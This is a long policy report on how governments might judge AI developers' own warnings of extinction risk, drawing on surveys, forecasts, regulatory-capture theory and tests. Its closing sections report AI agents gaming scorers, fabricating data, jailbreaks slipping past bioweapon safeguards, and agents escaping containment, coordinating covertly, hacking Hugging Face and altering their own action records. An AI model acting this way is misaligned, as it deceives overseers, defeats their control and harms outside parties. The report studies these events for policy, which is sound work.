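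Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for AI developers, but someone still has to decide which tests to run and what counts as success. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such choices arise early in research. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to see whether dioxin causes cancer, and their tumour counts differed. The 1990 panel, which the paper industry had commissioned, counted the fewest. This could happen without anyone lying, because pathologists can reasonably disagree about a borderline slide.

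Douglas concluded that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must never take the place of evidence. This suggests a workable split for AI policy, in which a public body sets the standard of proof and the size of the trial before testing starts, and the developer hands over the raw counts as well as its conclusions. A company that picks the standard after seeing the results has made a policy decision, even if everything in its report is true.

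### How an outsider can choose between experts

Officials who cannot judge a technical claim themselves can still ask how far to trust the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the arguments that rival experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess expertise rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a very similar list for such cases.

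Developers have excellent credentials but serious conflicts of interest. Their arguments are harder to assess than either. Goldman suggested that a layperson who can't follow a debate may still notice which side answers the other's objections. That requires an opponent who knows enough to object, and critics cannot rebut a claim about a model they have never used.

Agreement among experts adds little unless they reached their views independently. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than one. AI researchers are nothing like those followers, but Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic, with much the same evidence and many of the same colleagues, so their agreement should count for more than one opinion but less than three independent ones.

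Goldman thought track records were perhaps the best evidence available. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. Governments could likewise score developers on their predictions about what their next models will do, or how often their safeguards will fail. These scores would be little help in judging developers' forecasts of extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave.

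Officials need some expertise to apply these tests, because they have to tell a real rebuttal from a confident evasion, or know which past predictions were difficult. The tests also help most when experts disagree in public, but the developer may be the only expert on an unreleased model. A government can change that by hiring its own specialists or getting outsiders into the company.

### How regulators come to serve the industry

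The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why regulators end up serving the companies they oversee. In 1971 he concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", as Dickinson quotes him. If a rule costs 300 million people $2 a year each and the money is split equally among five companies, each company gains $120 million a year. The companies will hire lobbyists to keep the rule, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over $2. Stigler thought control over the entry of new competitors was among the favours industries wanted most, which is why critics of AI licensing cite him so often. His theory gives a reason to suspect any rule that the leading firms support, but it cannot show that a particular rule is bad.

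Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole treat information as central to the problem. Their model is easier to understand after considering what happens when a company reports its own risk and nobody can check.

Suppose that one in four new AI models is dangerous, and that only the developer knows which ones are. A dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion, so releasing it costs the public an expected $5 billion. Fixing it first would cost the developer $1 billion, so the public would want every dangerous model fixed. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, say $20 billion, so the 1% chance of disaster costs it an expected $200 million at most. If it cares only about money, it will skip the fix and report that the model is safe.

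Since developers of safe models send in the same report, the regulator learns nothing from it and still faces a one-in-four chance that any given model is dangerous. Letting every model through costs the public an average of $1.25 billion per model. Requiring the $1 billion fix for all of them is slightly better, but three-quarters of that money is spent on models that were already safe. If the regulator knew which models were dangerous, the average cost would be $250 million. The developers' private knowledge is therefore worth $750 million per model, but the regulator can't get it just by asking.

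Inspections backed by fines can make honest reporting cheaper than lying. Suppose fixing a model costs $800 million, and a developer caught in a false report must fix the model and also pay a fine. If inspectors catch half of all false reports, the fine has to exceed $800 million. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $7.2 billion, and if they catch none, no fine is large enough.

Mechanism design is economists' term for designing rules for people who have private information. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies it to AI, with a regulator that cannot observe what type of provider it faces. The example above leaves out a lot, including conscience and the possibility that the developer doesn't know the risk either, but its assumption about limited losses is realistic. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic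 AI incident. Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction, so inspectors would have to find the danger before release.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) adds a legislature that depends on an agency for its information. In the example, a developer with a dangerous model gains $800 million if an inspector who has found the danger keeps quiet. The developer could pass some of that gain to the inspector, perhaps through a well-paid job a few years later. One remedy in their model is to reduce what the industry has at stake. If the government paid half the cost of the fix, the inspector's silence would be worth only $300 million to the developer.

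Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance than when it gains from the legislature learning more. Influence in their model therefore doesn't simply go to whoever would pay most for it. An agency can help a group that gains from ignorance by withholding what it knows. If AI companies capture a regulator in this way, the sign may be a test that nobody ran or a report that nobody passed on, which is much harder to spot than a bad rule.

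Capture doesn't require a bargain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, movement of staff between industry and government, and power over the agenda as ways it happens without corruption. In writing about the financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak described another form, which he called cultural capture. He argued that regulators came to share bankers' assumptions because they identified with bankers, admired their status and knew them socially. AI agencies are exposed to this because few people understand frontier models, and most who do have worked for developers or hope to. *Both eyes open* (2023) makes the same point about careers, and suggests that a company would find it harder to win over many competing private regulators than a single public one. That may be true, but a company allowed to choose its regulator would need to win over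 only one.

A ban on hiring from the industry would remove much of the outlook that officials share with AI companies, but also most of the government's competence. Rules on officials' later employment, higher public salaries, and recruitment from universities or rival firms are less drastic, but each only partly reduces the problem. Finding out how much influence AI companies have had would require lobbying records and interviews.

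### When a company calls its own product dangerous

A company normally gains by making its product look safe, so a company that calls its product dangerous seems credible. American courts use similar reasoning. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement went so strongly against the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

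The most striking example of the argument is the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 for its first sale of shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that people inside and outside Anthropic had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for Anthropic's rival SpaceX.

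The length of Anthropic's risk section proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that isn't seen as an extinction risk, ran to 50,400 words. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

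Under American securities law, warning investors about a risk harms a company much less than it seems to. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of public companies' annual reports, notes that inadequate disclosure can lead to lawsuits or even criminal charges against executives. The law firm White & Case advises clients in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* that a full list of risks helps a company defend itself against claims of fraud. If an AI disaster destroys the value of its shares, Anthropic can reply that it warned the buyers, so its general sentence about humanity protects the company at least as much as it counts against it.

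The specific admissions are better evidence because they describe past events, investigators can check them, and they could put customers off. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one had taken administrator control using a password it discovered. It also conceded that people had already got round its safeguards. The company's assurance that it found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks is in its own favour, so it needs outside confirmation.

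Critics think the warnings help to sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology able to wipe out civilisation must also be able to handle office email, and that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need their technology to look that powerful. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and the pitch unintended. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is harsher, arguing that predictions of doom win press coverage and impress investors. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns rivals rather than customers or investors.

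The warning didn't deter investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). This has several possible explanations. Buyers may have taken the warning as a sign of power or as legal boilerplate, or they may have believed it and reasoned that declining to buy would not make them any safer.

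### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company's warning is evidence of sincere belief only to the extent that a company without that belief would be less likely to give it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to believe in the danger or not, and that 90% of believing companies would issue a warning. If 60% of the others would also issue one, because it helps sales or keeps rivals out, a warning should raise the observer's confidence that the company believes in the danger from 50% to only 60%. If just 10% of the others would, confidence should rise to 90%. The dispute is therefore about how profitable it is to warn of danger, and some of that can be investigated.

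One way to test whether a company's warnings are a sales pitch is to compare what it tells different audiences. If danger is a pitch to investors, it should be most prominent in the prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus closely and found a brief mention of existential risk, in the passive voice, from a company trying hard to sound normal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of disaster at between 10% and 25%, which is far blunter than "concerns have been raised". This counts against the sales theory, though lawyers tone down every prospectus. Advertising also fits the theory poorly. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes that included empowerment and efficiency, which are ordinary ways to sell software.

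Such comparisons should get easier because new state laws require developers to send regulators assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that they face two kinds of legal claims if these assessments differ from what they tell investors. A company that told Congress the danger was grave but told a regulator it was negligible would have to explain the difference.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its written statements. Federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That shows a willingness to lose business over a principle, but the principle was not about extinction. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. Both a cynical company and a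 sincere one that expected less careful rivals to take its place would behave that way. A long delay to a profitable model while competitors went ahead would be much stronger evidence that the company is sincere about extinction risk.

If the theory about deterring rivals is right, a company will favour rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it, both in the bills it supports and in the amendments it asks for in private.

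Internal documents would be the most revealing evidence, because they record what people said when they weren't trying to persuade outsiders. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some OpenAI staff saw a danger that management discounted, and a government that asked the company for its expert opinion would probably have received management's view.

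## What surveys and forecasts say about extinction risk

A company and a few of its worried employees can sincerely believe its products are dangerous and still be wrong, so it matters how many other people who understand AI share their view. Over the past decade, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, policy specialists and skilled forecasters about extinction risk from AI. Their median answers range from below 0.5% to 10%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the questions described different events.

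### One survey, several headlines

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from the autumn of 2023, which is old for this field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. They gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question to see how much the wording mattered. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.

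| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

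The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean is the ordinary average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost exactly the figures in the first row. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful in a cost-benefit calculation, because a government that can't tell which researcher is right should give some weight to every answer, including the highest.

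Between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the version they saw. A journalist could therefore give any of three defensible summaries of the same data: "AI researchers put the risk at 5%", "AI researchers put it at 16%" or "about half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance".

The second row shows that wording affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Yet the people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The 2022 results showed the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. Respondents were also inconsistent about timing. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing so at every occupation only by 2116.

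Wording can affect answers far more among people who have given the subject little thought. In a related study that Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another, which included examples of very unlikely events with their odds. AI researchers' expertise may make their answers less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows by how much.

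None of the four questions separates extinction from other existential catastrophes, so the figures are closer to estimates of existential risk than of extinction risk. Someone who expects humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines would give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die.

### Who answers, and why they disagree

A survey that 85% of people ignore may over-represent those who care about its subject. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as in the first row of the table. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, and the question differed slightly, but the most likely reason for most of the gap between the results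 is that these people had chosen to attend.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. Field had reached most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

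Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements rather than giving a probability. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but reporting only the first figure would hide this overlap.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others thought that advanced systems would develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

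Field sees this as a gap in knowledge that better communication might close. That may be right, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry could have led them to the knowledge. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some of the standard mathematics of machine learning, but there were only about ten of them, too few to support firm conclusions about the profession.

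In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which also weakens the idea that everyone who works close to the technology becomes alarmed. It's possible that few of them worked at a frontier developer, though, so this doesn't show what people with access to the most capable models believe.

### Forecasts of disasters short of extinction

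Many recent studies cover smaller disasters, which are easier to define and sometimes have precedents. Their figures describe a different event from the researchers' 5%, though they often look alarming next to it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, which consults experts in rounds. Each expert first gives ratings and reasons in private. The organisers then send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group by reputation, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come from reading a question differently. The method can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares, and experts may move towards the group's view just to conform.

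This panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, who completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Some were invited and others volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 (20%) took part. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

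The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% if everyone took "pragmatic" precautions. The organisers left that term vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A million deaths would be appalling, but that is about one person in 8,000. The financial threshold is even lower in relative terms. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone 160 times as much. A respondent could therefore have answered 20% because they expected an expensive cyberattack, while giving extinction no chance at all.

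The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, runs a panel that allows a closer comparison. The panel's founding white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out a plan for monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who have predicted near-term events with unusual accuracy.

The panel's newest results on risk come from May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability for a single category of risk, even though their question covered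 a slightly shorter period and set a much higher threshold for deaths. Part of the difference may come from the Delphi study's use of means rather than medians and its inclusion of political harms. Its organisers also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried.

The panel also considered a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Its forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of this event at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures were 1% and 10%. A reader who thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would estimate about 6% by 2100.

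That forecast includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as an AI-assisted plague that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves billions of survivors. When the institute asked superforecasters about both outcomes in 2022, they thought an AI catastrophe of this size was more than five times as likely as extinction.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In the post that VandeHei and Allen printed, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Allowing for the severity of the event and the deadline, that is much higher than any of the estimates above. The panel's median expert, assuming very rapid progress, gave half that probability to a disaster a tenth as deadly happening by 2050. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considers the current risk low and was speaking of future systems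 without proper safeguards.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback and used to work at OpenAI, warned of danger over a shorter period. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He argued that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. "High" could mean 15% or 60%, and a takeover need not kill everyone, so his remark can't be compared directly with a survey answer. But Christiano also explained how he thinks the danger would arise, and other researchers can test that explanation.

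The letter that well over a thousand AI company employees signed in July 2026 contains even less information about probability. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Someone who puts extinction risk at 1% could sign that as readily as someone who puts it at 50% or someone worried mainly about cyberattacks. The letter does show that many people besides a few safety researchers want a way to slow development, but it can't show what share of employees agree, because those who disagree don't sign.

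People in all these groups chose to join them. Those who dismiss the risk of extinction are unlikely to take a job preventing it, and those who think extinction is almost certain may refuse to work for a company building AI. Hubinger's colleagues therefore come mostly from the people in between, and a random sample of equally skilled engineers doing the same work might give a different estimate.

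The people who give these estimates have conflicting interests. AI company employees often own shares, which could lose value in a slowdown but gain value if the company is known for powerful technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Academic safety researchers own no such shares, but their grants depend on funders believing in the danger. Researchers who build AI have the opposite incentive, since alarm could bring restrictions on their work. Superforecasters perhaps have the least at stake in the answer, but also the least technical knowledge of AI.

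### Do good forecasters give better answers?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together people with each of those two kinds of knowledge. AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, the estimates Narayanan and Kapoor used to show how far experts diverge. The institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, put them in teams and offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in the four months they had to persuade each other.

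The format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that teammates wrote their notes hastily and that feedback took more than a week to arrive. Commenters also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

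Another result suggests that the dispute isn't only about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general sense of how fragile the world is, or how often the worst happens, could explain high estimates for all three, whereas knowledge of neural networks can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this question and three about standard tests of language models,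 superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

The experts, who were more worried about extinction, did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

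The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on extinction. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so accuracy about AI could still be linked to those views. Such a link will be hard to find, however, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about what would happen after the next few years, so events in that period can't show which group is right.

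Fast progress is still relevant to the first of the three parts Tokson divided the forecast into, whether AI surpasses people in general ability. Forecasters who were wrong about how soon that would happen should revise their whole estimate, even if their views on the other two parts stay the same. When the superforecasters were asked in 2022 to assume that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to 1%.

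The superforecasters have since come much closer to that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The definitions differ from those of 2022, but by the superforecasters' own earlier reasoning, 0.38% is probably now too low to represent their view.

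The remaining disagreement is about whether capable AI would turn on people and whether people could stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project that brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A good record of predicting test scores or the Olympiad medal is little help in choosing between these estimates, because it shows insight into how fast models improve but not into whether an army could retake a data centre.

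### What a government can take from the numbers

In the 2023 survey, more than 1,500 published AI researchers, just under 9% of the people contacted, gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. The most sceptical reading of the survey assumes that everyone who didn't respond thought the danger was zero, which would make the median answer zero. Even on that reading, the worry is too common to dismiss as one company's sales pitch. But the surveys can't establish what the typical informed person believes, let alone whether that belief is correct.

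The same reasons rule out a precise figure. In Jones's model, an eightfold difference in the estimated risk can make the difference between heavy spending and none. Naming a cause doubled the median estimate among AI researchers, and a change in format changed the public's estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands. If a government puts one number from this literature into a formula, the result will depend mostly on who was asked and how.

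Experts' concern also doesn't mean they agree on what to do. In 2023, 70% of the AI researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but when asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The Delphi experts assigned the main responsibility for reducing most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments and standards bodies that oversee them. Saeri and colleagues add that voluntary action by developers is insufficient, because a company that slows down bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. Experts who think a company should do most of the safety work may still want someone else to judge whether it has succeeded.

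## What laboratory tests and recorded incidents show

Researchers test current AI models for abilities and behaviors that would probably have to appear before AI could cause human extinction. They check whether a model helps people make weapons, whether it breaks rules to finish a task, and whether its operators can contain it. Since July 2026 they have also had serious real-world incidents to study. This evidence is firmer than the forecasts, but it covers only the early part of any route to extinction.

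### Help with biology

One fear is that AI will let someone with little training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this idea. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks involving a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

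Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures they didn't finish. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

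The trial's results make a very large boost from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

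Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, according to the system card, the safety document released with the model. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A model that reaches the lower threshold already gives governments reason to worry about mass casualties. The higher threshold matters more for extinction, since a disease able to kill nearly everyone would have to be far worse than any known weapon.

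Safeguards on released models reduce this danger but don't remove it. The security company Gray Swan tries to trick models into helping with biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.9% of attempts got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 6.2% got past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the 2.9% rate, someone who made about 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and closed the account. The Hong trial suggests that someone who got an answer from a model would still be far from producing a virus.

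### Cheating on tasks

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits flaws in its scoring, as Christiano warned. This matters for loss of control because the model is already pursuing something other than what its operators want, even if the stakes are trivial.

Gray Swan's test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, cheat on ordinary work. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explained. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds results for several models to those on Gray Swan's front page:

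| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable in capable AI, and some developers have found ways to make cheating rare.

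The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and found that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under some of the warnings.

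Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found cheating in all five models it put through hacking tests. It used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules, and warned that the monitor probably missed some. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

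A model that deletes the wrong file is far less dangerous than one that threatens humanity. The argument for taking cheating seriously is that it may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to cut the test environment off from the internet.

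OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training started leaving messages for each other on an internal system, although they were supposed to work separately. Some also reached the internet. Staff noticed part of this in late May, but those who handled an outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents soon resumed contact. From 10 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

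Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Forlini, they found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

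OpenAI (2026) initially said the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they put a lot of effort into altering records of their own actions. OpenAI's later report adds that the attack gained them nothing, because its version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to beat.

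OpenAI's records show that one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. Another paused because its task did not cover damage to real systems, and a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Impossible tasks seem to have led to much of this behavior. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed.

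The incident is strong evidence that current agents can escape containment, coordinate and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. It is much weaker evidence about what a released model would do, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and given the agents a hacking test. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, a test score, and nothing in the published record suggests that they were trying to harm people.

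### Tens of thousands of other incidents

The companies found many more cases once they started looking. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In one, a model made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 of these. Both cases are useful evidence because they happened outside hacking tests.

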